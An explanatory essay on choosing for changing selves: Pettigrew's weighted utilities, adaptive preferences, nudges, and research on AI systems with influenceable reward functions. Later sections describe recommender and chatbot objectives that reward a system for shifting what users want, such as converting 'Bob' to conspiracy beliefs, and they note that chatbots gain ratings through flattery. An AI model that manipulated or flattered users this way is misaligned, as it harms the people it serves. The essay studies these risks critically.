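The conflict between selves would be easier to handle if they were all estimating the same thing. Pettigrew calls the view that they are the One True Utility Solution. It holds that outcomes have an objective value and that people's utilities are their best estimates of it. Ralph Wedgwood has defended a similar view. New parents sometimes talk as though it were true when they say that holding their baby taught them how important family is.

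In Pettigrew's example, Effie is 20 and deciding whether to join the army. She thinks that a soldier's life is objectively worth either 9 or 1, with equal probability, and that a civilian's is worth 5, so both options are worth 5 to her now. By the age of 30 she will be 90 per cent sure of one of the two figures for army life, so she will value it at 8.2 or 1.8. She now considers these equally likely, and their average is 5. Her present estimate already allows for everything she expects to learn, so she gets the same answer whether she uses her present value or the average of her possible future ones.

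When a person can predict which way a choice will change her preferences, she has to ask whether the change would make her better informed. A man who has just eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms may know that he will soon be confident he is floating in space, but he has no reason to believe it now. A person who expects to become more selfish could discount her later opinions in the same way.

Pettigrew objects that the view needs far too many objective facts. Most people would agree that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. It's much harder to believe there is a fact about whether studying particle physics is better than playing in a band, and the calculation also requires a fact about how much better. If there are no such facts, a person's later self can disagree with their earlier self without either being mistaken.

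### Weighing the selves together

Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person's selves as a group that has to reach a joint decision. Suppose a possible future s includes a complete description of how a person's life goes, with the utilities she has at each time. If u₁(s), u₂(s) and so on are the values her past, present and later selves give to that life, its combined utility is

U(s) = a₁·u₁(s) + a₂·u₂(s) + … + aₙ·uₙ(s),

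where the weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1. The value of an option is the average of U over the futures it may lead to, each multiplied by the probability she now gives it.

His main example is Aneri, who has offers from the police and from her local council, where she would be a conservation officer. She now values conformity only slightly more than making her own decisions. Police work would leave her few decisions to make, so with her present values she would find it frustrating. But people often take on values that suit their jobs, and as a police officer she would probably come to care much more about conformity. The job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Some illustrative numbers are:

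| | Value to her present self | Value to her later self in that job |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 10 | 10 |
| Police | 2 | 11 |

Leave her past selves aside and let a be the weight of her present self. Conservation is worth 10 whatever a is. The police job is worth

2a + 11(1 − a) = 11 − 9a,

which is more than 10 only if a is below one ninth. The officer she would become must count more than eight times as much as the woman who is choosing.

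This assumes that her values are certain to change. Let q be the probability that they do, and suppose that otherwise the police job will still be worth 2 to her later on. Its value is then

2 + 9q(1 − a),

so it beats conservation only if q(1 − a) is more than 8/9. Even if her present self has no weight at all, Aneri should refuse the police job unless she is about 89 per cent sure it will change her.

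The result depends heavily on the numbers. In Pettigrew's example, the police job is worth 3 now and 10 later, while conservation is worth 5 throughout. The police job is the better choice whenever the present self's weight is below five sevenths.

Pettigrew combines the utilities of a person's selves at different times but uses only the present self's beliefs. Someone deciding for a group can listen to everybody's opinion about the facts and then rely on his own best estimate without treating anyone unfairly, because they all wanted the estimate to be accurate. But if he listens to everybody's wishes and then follows his own, the others have a complaint. Pettigrew thinks the same holds between a person's selves.

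He also argues for averaging on the grounds that a joint utility function should be no further than necessary from the functions it combines. If one self values an outcome at 2 and another values it at 11, a joint value of 12 is needlessly far from both. For several outcomes at once, he proves that if a joint function isn't a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self's function. The proof needs assumptions about how to measure distance between utility functions. It also doesn't favour any particular weights, since every weighted average meets the requirement.

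### Putting two selves on one scale

The calculation compares a 2 from one self with an 11 from another, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's method lets the zero point and unit be set arbitrarily for each self. Suppose Aneri, once she was a police officer, would value the police job at 11 and conservation at 4. Values of 9 and 2 would describe the officer's preferences equally well. But with 9 in place of 11, the police job can't beat conservation, whatever weight her later self's values get.

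In an ordinary group, shifting one member's zero point doesn't change how the options rank, because it adds the same amount to every option. Aneri's police-officer self exists in only one of the two lives, so shifting that self's zero point raises or lowers only that option. The analyst therefore has to match both the unit and the zero point across selves.

Pettigrew considers several ways to do this. The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in other people's places and judging whether it is better to be one person with one outcome or another person with a different one. Aneri could try this with her later self, but if Paul is right about transformative experiences, she can't imagine that self well enough.

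Another rule sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Pettigrew objects with the example of a man who keeps imagining worse and worse torments. Each new torment becomes the 0 on his scale and moves other outcomes closer to 1, so his utility for a lemon ice cream rises even though he wants it no more than before.

A more promising idea is to find things a person values equally before and after the change. The philosopher Jacob Ross proposed a similar method for comparing moral theories. Joining the police presumably wouldn't alter Aneri's taste for chocolate or vanilla ice cream. But utilities apply to complete outcomes, and eating chocolate ice cream as a police officer is part of a life she would come to value more. At most, the gap in utility between chocolate and vanilla stays the same, which is enough to match the units of her old and new utility scales but not their zero points.

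Pettigrew's solution, which he calls matching intervals, is to compare the change in an outcome's value over time with the gap in value between two outcomes at one time. Suppose that Aneri's present self values teaching at 1, police work at 2, shop work at 4 and conservation at 10. She judges that her liking for police work would rise by as much as the present gap between conservation and teaching, which is 9, so her later self would value it at 11. She also judges that her liking for conservation would fall by as much as the present gap between conservation and shop work, which is 6. That puts conservation at 4 for her later self, and the two judgements together fix the later self's whole scale.

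These judgements are difficult because only someone who has been through the change can compare both sides, and Aneri has to decide beforehand. She could ask serving officers how their values changed, but they may not remember, since most of the people in Sharman's study whose treatment wishes had changed didn't remember either. A two-point shift in the later self's zero is enough to rule out the police job, so Aneri shouldn't rely on a narrow lead for either option.

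### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew thinks that rationality puts very few limits on the weights, but that some weights are more reasonable than others. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, reports that Pettigrew uses Parfit's ideas to argue that a self should count for more the closer it is to the present one, for example in shared memories and similar values. This protects people from dropping their values as soon as others would be easier to satisfy. Pettigrew also holds that past selves deserve some weight if the present self is justly benefiting from their sacrifices.

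Closeness counts strongly against the police job. To take it, Aneri would have to give her later self more than eight times the weight of her present self, even though the later self's values differ from her present ones. Weighting each self by how long it lasts gives the opposite result. If she kept her present values for two years of training and then had a police officer's values for thirty, her present self would have a weight of 2/32, or one sixteenth, and the formula would favor the police job. Both calculations use the same formula and differ only in the weights.

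Burri's main criticism is that, for this reason, the theory gives little practical guidance. She discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that in retirement he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew favours committing the money, because Fernando is closer to his present self than to his retired one.

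Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit her money to portraits. Burri thinks one could reasonably argue that her later values are morally better and so should get more weight. Pettigrew's theory allows further reasons for choosing weights, so it can accommodate this view, but it could accommodate the opposite view too. Someone who has already decided can usually find weights that support the decision. Burri still recommends the book and doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

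The formula has some use even when nobody can agree on exact weights. Aneri can work out that choosing the police job requires a present weight below one ninth, and ask herself whether any reason she accepts could justify a weight that low. This is easier than naming the right weight, and it will be enough for many decisions.

### Unstable choices

Another problem with the rule, which Pettigrew discusses at length, is that its advice can depend on how detailed the description of an outcome is. The following case adapts his numbers.

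A woman is deciding whether to adopt a child. Staying childless is worth 1 to her now and later. Adopting is worth 2 to her now, whether the child turns out quiet or lively, and she thinks the two are equally likely. As a parent she would value a quiet child at 6 and a lively one at −10. She would also come to believe, without any good evidence, that the child was 75 per cent likely to be quiet. With that belief, her later self would value adopting at

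0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−10) = 2.

If the outcome is described only as "adopting", it is worth 2 to both selves, and she should adopt. If the description includes the child's temperament, the rule uses her present belief that the chances are even. The later self's utilities then average −2, and weighting the two selves equally gives adopting a value of 0, so she should stay childless.

Pettigrew replies that only one level of detail is correct. The description must include everything that any of the woman's selves cares about, so that further detail would not change any self's utilities. In this case it must include the child's temperament, and the answer is to stay childless. This removes the ambiguity but makes the utilities much harder to elicit, because an analyst would have to list everything the woman cares about now or might come to care about, and then ask about the combinations.

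Choices can also reverse over time, because the present self changes. Suppose Fernando always gives his present self a weight of 0.8 and his other self 0.2, and each self values its own plan at 10 and the other plan at 0. Today, charity is worth 8 and portraits are worth 2. When he retires, portraits will be worth 8 and charity 2. If the pension scheme charged £10 to make the commitment and £10 to cancel it, he might pay £20 and end up with the portraits he could have had for nothing. If he foresaw this, he would look for a commitment he couldn't cancel, as the young Russian did.

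Fixed weights would prevent the reversal. If Fernando gave his working self a weight of 0.6 and his retired self 0.4 at every age, charity would always be worth 6 and portraits 4. But he would then have to keep favouring his working self after he had retired. Fernando is exploitable because he weights selves by their closeness to his present one, as Pettigrew recommends.

Pettigrew denies that being exploitable in this way makes a person irrational. The comparison with a group supports him. If one person paid £10 to make a donation and another paid £10 to cancel it, together they would be £20 poorer, but neither would have reasoned badly. The comparison is weaker for someone who thinks of his life as a single project. Fernando pays both fees from the same bank account and could have predicted both.

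### Wishes about other times

Bykvist's 2007 theory assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life he might lead. In a 2022 paper he extended it to attitudes that change within a life, and Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, criticises the result. Both discuss an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, about someone who wants adventure when young and quiet when old, and gets each at the right time. Moreno gives it these numbers:

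| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self's view | 10 | −5 |
| Old self's view | −3 | 7 |

Bykvist counts only each self's view of its own time, so the person's well-being is 10 in youth and 7 in old age. Moreno replies that this confuses two questions. She measures how well off the person is in youth by adding up everything the young self cares about, including the dull old age to come, which gives 10 − 5 = 5. The old self's total is −3 + 7 = 4. She measures how good the adventurous youth is for the person by adding both selves' views of it, which gives 10 − 3 = 7. The quiet old age gets 7 − 5 = 2. Both methods give the whole life a total of 9.

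Bykvist had argued against adding the two selves' ratings with a case in which the young self rates youth at −2 and old age at −4, and the old self rates them at 2 and 4. The ratings of each period add up to 0, yet the person's life has surely improved. Moreno agrees. She says the two periods are equally good for the person, but the person is much better off when old because the young self's ratings total −6 and the old self's total 6.

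Moreno thinks Bykvist's theory seems convincing because people misread what the numbers mean. Someone who loves grapes now but will dislike them later may rate "grapes in old age" highly when he only means that he would enjoy some grapes today, and doesn't care whether his older self eats any. In that case, only each self's view of its own time matters, as Bykvist says. But if the young self does care what happens later, she sees no reason to ignore this.

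On her account, though, events in old age help determine how well off someone was at twenty, which many people will find hard to accept. Bykvist denies only that wishes about other times affect how well off a person is at any particular time. He allows that they may affect the value of a whole life, so the two views are closer than they first appear.

Moreno's distinction also matters for Aneri. Her present self values the police job at 2, and an analyst should ask what she means by the 2. She may mean only that she would be miserable as a police officer with her present values. If those values are certain to change, she will never lead that life, and the 2 shouldn't count against the job. The police job is then worth 11 and conservation 10. She may instead mean that she doesn't want to become someone who cares so much about conformity, however content she would be. The 2 then reflects a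 wish about her future, and she has to decide how much weight to give it.

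## Identifying long-term goals when others influence them

Aneri can at least see that the police job would change her values and decide whether she wants that. People's values can also be changed by others who never ask their permission, or by circumstances that nobody chose. Parents, employers, advertisers and video sites all affect what people want, some deliberately. An analyst who then asks about a person's goals will get sincere answers and may well derive a consistent utility function from them, since preferences can satisfy the axioms whatever their origin.

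Philosophers have tried to say which preferences are a person's own by looking at how a preference arose, whether the person endorses it, and what the person would want if they knew more.

### How the preference arose

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster took this as his model in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He called a preference adaptive when it has shifted, without the person intending or noticing it, to fit what she can get. Elster was arguing against the view that a society should simply satisfy the wants people have. If people stop wanting whatever is out of reach, a government could satisfy them by taking options away.

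Suppose every orchestra turns the violinist down. She used to give the ordinary seat a utility of 0.8 and teaching 0.3, but now she says she would rather teach. On Elster's account, the analyst should find out why her preference changed. If she stopped wanting the seat only because it was painful to want something she couldn't have, the new preference is adaptive and a poor guide to what is good for her. But she may have deliberately tried to care more about teaching, which Elster called character planning, or spent a term in a school and found that she loved it. A late offer from an orchestra would help tell these cases apart. Elster expected adaptive preferences to reverse when the missing option returns, whereas a preference learned from experience would remain.

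The same doubt applies to whole groups. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and risk. A woman who has only seen men run farms may sincerely say she doesn't want to run one.

But every preference has a history that the person didn't fully choose. The violinist may love music only because her parents made her practise, and few people would say she should therefore discount that love. Adapting can also be wise, as when a man who can no longer climb mountains comes to prefer chess. The criterion therefore needs a way to separate good histories from bad ones. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that the person's own endorsement could do this, and that many adaptive preferences are worth pursuing.

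### Whether the person endorses it

The best-known account of endorsement comes from a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He described two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates it and wants a different desire to guide what he does, so when he takes the drug, he is moved by a force that isn't his own. The other is glad to have the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The desire for the drug belongs to the second man in a way that it doesn't belong to the first.

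An analyst can ask people what they want and then whether they are content to want it. Asking the second question would rule out many cravings and habits. But other people can also change what someone wishes he wanted. Suppose recruiters for a sect keep a lonely man away from his friends for months. He ends up wanting to give the sect his savings, and he is proud of wanting to.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposed that people should reflect on how they came to have their goals as well as on the goals themselves. Some converts would change their minds once they learned how the recruiters worked, while others would be grateful even for the tricks used on them.

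### What the person would want with better information

In "Moral Realism" (1986), the American philosopher Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagined a Lonnie with full knowledge of himself and his situation, and asked what this adviser would want the actual Lonnie to want. The adviser would want him to want clear fluids. What the adviser wants for himself would be a less useful guide, because he wouldn't need a doctor's opinion and the actual Lonnie might.

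In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for a future AI. In his simplest example, Fred wants box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should give him box B. Yudkowsky went beyond correcting factual mistakes and asked what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He asked this about humanity as a whole, and "coherent" refers to the points on which people's extrapolated wishes agree.

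Better information corrects clear mistakes such as Lonnie's and Fred's, but it is harder to apply to life goals because nobody can interview the ideal adviser. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, doubt that anyone could reach the required state of mind. Someone therefore has to predict the adviser's opinion, and may substitute their own. David Sobel raised another problem in 1994. For some Amish people, not knowing the alternatives is part of the life they lead, so an adviser who knows them all can't find out what that life is like.

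The criteria can also disagree. The violinist's preference for teaching looks adaptive, but she endorses it. Whether she would keep it if she were better informed depends on facts she may never learn, such as how dull she would find playing at the back of an orchestra's violin section.

### Asking for approval afterwards

Governments need a test they can apply to whole populations. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that influence people but leave every option open, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Their test was whether a nudge leaves people better off "as judged by themselves".

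Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, asks whether the person would be glad of the nudge afterwards if she had time to think, all the relevant evidence and no irrational biases. Someone who values making her own mistakes could like the result and still wish that nobody had steered her towards it.

Sunstein himself, writing with L. A. Paul, later found a flaw in the test. Suppose a man slightly prefers to stay childless, and the government nudges him into adopting. As a father he loves the child and is glad he was nudged. The nudge passes the test, but only because it caused him to approve of it.

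Another of Pettigrew's cases, based on one by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, shows that later approval of a choice can be poor evidence that the choice was right. Deborah has a virus and can conceive now or wait three months. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting. Once she has a child, she will love that child and wouldn't exchange it for any other. So if she conceives now, she will later be glad she did, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

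Asking both before and after the nudge would block these two cases, but it would allow others that seem just as wrong. Pettigrew gives these utilities for a man who already leans towards adopting.

| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After staying childless | 120 | 128 |

He prefers parenthood at every point, so a nudge towards it would pass the test both times. But the nudge would move him from a life he could keep valuing at 120 to one he would value at 12.

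Pettigrew's remedy is to ask at both times but to answer with the weighted average from his theory of choice. With three quarters of the weight on the present self, adopting is worth

¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99,

which is less than 120, so the nudge fails. For the man who slightly preferred to stay childless, Pettigrew supposes that a childless life would always be worth 12, while parenthood is worth 8 beforehand and 128 afterwards. With the same weights, adopting is worth 38, and the nudge passes.

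That result is odd, because the approval that the nudge creates is what made the original test suspect. Here that approval is so strong that the later self needs only a little over one thirtieth of the weight. A government could pass the test by choosing nudges whose results people come to love intensely. But Pettigrew also requires the government to know what weights the man gives his selves, or to have strong evidence of how he would set them, which is a high bar.

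Pettigrew also considers a government that nudges without such evidence. The new father endorses his goals on reflection, so by that criterion nobody has violated his autonomy. Yet Pettigrew still thinks the nudge is wrong, because a powerful body has shaped its citizens' goals, much as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. An analyst couldn't discover this objection by studying the father's preferences, because it concerns who influenced him and how much power they had.

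### A decision process whose rewards change

Carroll and colleagues describe the problem mathematically, with a focus on AI systems that interact with the same person over a long period. They begin with a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. At each step, a system takes an action, the situation changes, and a reward function scores what happened. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total reward.

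The model also includes the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can get different scores in different states of mind. The system's actions can change θ.

Influence needs a comparison, and Carroll and colleagues compare with inaction. Write π for the system's policy and π₀ for the policy of always doing nothing. The system influences the person if

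P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀),

meaning that her states of mind are likely to develop differently from how they would have without it. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is best by that objective does this. The definition includes side effects that nobody intended.

It is less clear what inaction means for a video site than for an assistant, because an assistant can stay silent but a site has to show its visitors something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ranking items by readers' votes as inaction, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

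Their main example is Bob. A system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him conspiracy-minded for the next step, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. His natural and conspiracy-minded selves score each step as follows.

| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-minded Bob | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, natural Bob gives a total of 30 to being left alone and −300 to seeing conspiracy theories at every step. Conspiracy-minded Bob gives the same two options −300 and 300. No policy is best for both versions of Bob, and Carroll and colleagues call such a process normatively ambiguous.

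Now suppose Bob starts in his natural state, and the system adds up the scores from whichever Bob exists at each step. If it leaves him alone for n steps, the total is 10n. If it shows him conspiracy theories throughout, it loses 100 at the first step, while he still objects, and gains 100 at every later one:

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100n − 200.

Over two steps, leaving him alone totals 20 and converting him totals 0, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so it converts him.

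Making systems plan only a short way ahead would protect Bob, but it doesn't work in general. Clickbait attracts people at once and disappoints them later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Planning further ahead gives a system more ways to influence people and more time for later gains to make up for early losses, but it also makes the system account for long-term harm.

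### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a system could have. The table also uses their example of Derek, adapted from Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate a poet's life, and an assistant can push him into it.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Converts Bob, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
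| Final reward | The self at the end, looking back | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Keeps Bob conspiracy-minded if he starts that way, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the system | Gives up on helping him to improve on those selves, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Forbids good influence along with bad |
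| Myopic reward | The present self, one step at a time | Serves clickbait and can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has picked as the right one | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it may still turn him into someone else |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Video sites come close to optimizing the real-time objective when they train their recommendations on clicks, since a click reflects what the viewer wants at that moment. Chatbots are usually trained on something like the final objective, because people rate their answers after reading them. This objective resembles the later-approval test and has the same flaw, since a chatbot can earn better ratings through flattery.

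If the system uses only the initial self's preferences, it gains nothing directly from changing the person's later preferences, which it ignores, but the results can still be bad. Derek's first self wants him to be a poet, so the assistant keeps him writing even though he now scores every step at −10. If Bob starts out conspiracy-minded, the system will make him so again whenever he drifts back to his natural state. Asking him for his preferences again from time to time may not help, because he will ask for the same thing.

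The privileged objective could use the preferences of Railton's adviser or Yudkowsky's extrapolated person. Carroll and colleagues don't object to it if somebody picks the right self, but this doesn't answer the original question of which self to pick.

ParetoUD tries to avoid the question. A policy is allowed only if every self the person could become finds it at least as good as inaction:

E[total R_θ under π] ≥ E[total R_θ under π₀], for every θ.

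Among the policies that meet this condition, the system must choose one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. Suppose a bored pupil and the keen one she may become would both prefer to have a tutor. The tutor can then teach her, even though the lessons will change what she wants. For Bob's natural self, each conspiracy theory is 110 worse than being left alone, so only inaction is allowed.

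Inaction always meets ParetoUD's first condition, but it fails the second whenever some action would help one self and harm none, so Kanwal and Tran's objection that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is mistaken. A more serious fault is that the objective gives a veto to selves who would exist only if the system created them. Natural Bob might want a course on checking sources, but the system would have to refuse if conspiracy-minded Bob would hate it.

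### Why the numbers can't settle the question

In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. A digital trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. After exercising, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions change Diana's state of mind in the same way. Yet many people would side with energetic Diana and with natural Bob. Any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so these people would judge it wrong in at least one of them.

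A defender of the real-time objective could accept both conversions and say that Bob gains from his. This assumes that natural Bob and conspiracy-minded Bob score on the same scale, which a person's different selves need not do. Natural Bob might also have given a lower score if he had known how the system would use it. A score below −170 would have prevented the conversion over three steps, and a score below −8,900 would have prevented it over a hundred. But conspiracy-minded Bob could raise his own scores in response, and there is no obvious limit to how far either would go.

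A fuller description could distinguish the two cases, for example by recording how each preference arose. Carroll and colleagues think including everything relevant would be very hard in practice. Someone would also have to decide what is relevant, and Elster, Frankfurt and Railton would give different answers. In Bob's case, unlike in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the preferences of both selves are already known, but the system still has no basis for choosing between them.

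### How much systems change what people want

Bob changes in a single step because the example is built that way. Researchers who study real systems have mostly measured moods, opinions and habits, and many of the effects they found are small.

Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users that found that altering the emotional tone of the posts people saw changed the emotions they expressed. The change was tiny, at around one word in a thousand. In 2025 Naijia Liu and colleagues reported four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that looked like YouTube. The researchers made the real recommendations more balanced or more slanted, which had little effect on people's political opinions. The exposure was short, so the experiments don't rule out slower changes.

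Before the 2018 US election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues came closer to measuring a change in preferences by paying people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Afterwards, these people held less polarised views, reported greater well-being, put a lower value on Facebook and continued to use it less. Facebook may have inflated the earlier value by forming a habit, or the break may have lowered the later one by forming another. The experiment shows that their preference changed, but it can't show which value was their own.

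Conversation can have larger effects. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving money is stronger evidence of persuasion than a survey answer, but neither a donation nor a changed opinion is the same as a changed life goal. Someone can give to a charity today and keep the same plans for the next ten years, and a person who learns new facts may change her opinion while still wanting the same things.

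Goals also change for ordinary reasons, and anyone trying to help has to notice. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of the 470 experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The figure doesn't subtract the changes people show over two uneventful weeks, so some of those ratings might have changed anyway. The preferences were also everyday ones, such as those about food, planning and work habits.

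Li and colleagues then tested whether language models detect such changes. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 invented users. In one case, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct answers, but she mentions only the new job. The model must choose the reply that fits her new preference from five options, one of which fits her old preference.

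The best of 25 models chose the correct reply 52.8 per cent of the time. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated reply in 29.2 per cent of cases on average, compared with 25 per cent if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. They were 2.7 percentage points less accurate about changed preferences than about unchanged ones, so failing to notice a change explains only a small part of their errors.

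Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5 and 63.5 per cent on a smaller set of 200 questions. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points.

The correct answers in this test are guesses about what people usually want. For 60 questions, Li and colleagues showed three human judges the old preference and the life event, and a majority picked the intended new preference in 52. A real chief executive might still love Socratic discussion, and an assistant that assumed otherwise and stopped offering it could help cause the change it predicted. Asking her would be safer, although a question can influence her too.

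### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran think it is pointless to look for a system that doesn't influence preferences, because anything that structures people's choices affects what they come to want. They propose governing that influence instead. In their model, a person has several layers of preference at once, from momentary urges through practical goals and commitments to broad values. The model also separates a system's actions from the way its designers present information and options, so that people can tell which of the two caused a change.

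The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, and it must respect limits on how her preferences develop. Her layers of preference should stay coherent with each other, and she should endorse the outcome on reflection. Kanwal and Tran also want her values to rest on sound beliefs, be safe from manipulation, and develop in ways that leave her able to act when the future is uncertain.

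The coherence limit adds up the conflict between layers over time. If D_t measures how far the layers disagree at step t, a policy is allowed only if

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε,

where γ is at most 1 and can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the total the designers will tolerate.

This limit can favour the wrong kind of help. Suppose a man drinks heavily but values being a reliable father. With an assistant's support, he could stop after ten months of struggle in which his layers disagree by 0.8 each month, for a total of 8 if γ is 1. The assistant could instead persuade him within a month that reliability doesn't matter much, for a total of 0.8. With a tolerance of 5, the formula allows the second policy and forbids the first. Kanwal and Tran would want his drinking to give way to his deeper commitment, but the sum doesn't depend on which layer changes.

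Their endorsement limit measures how much the person, judging by the preferences she ends up with, would wish things had gone differently. Bob, once conspiracy-minded, would have no such wish, so this limit alone would allow his conversion. The later-approval test has the same flaw, and here the limits on false beliefs and manipulation have to make up for it.

Those limits may well protect Bob, since most conspiracy theories are false. They help less with the father if the assistant tells him nothing untrue and only keeps reminding him how pleasant an evening with friends can be. Someone can call this manipulation only after deciding which influences are legitimate. Someone also has to set the tolerances, and a company that earns money from people's attention would have a reason to set them high.
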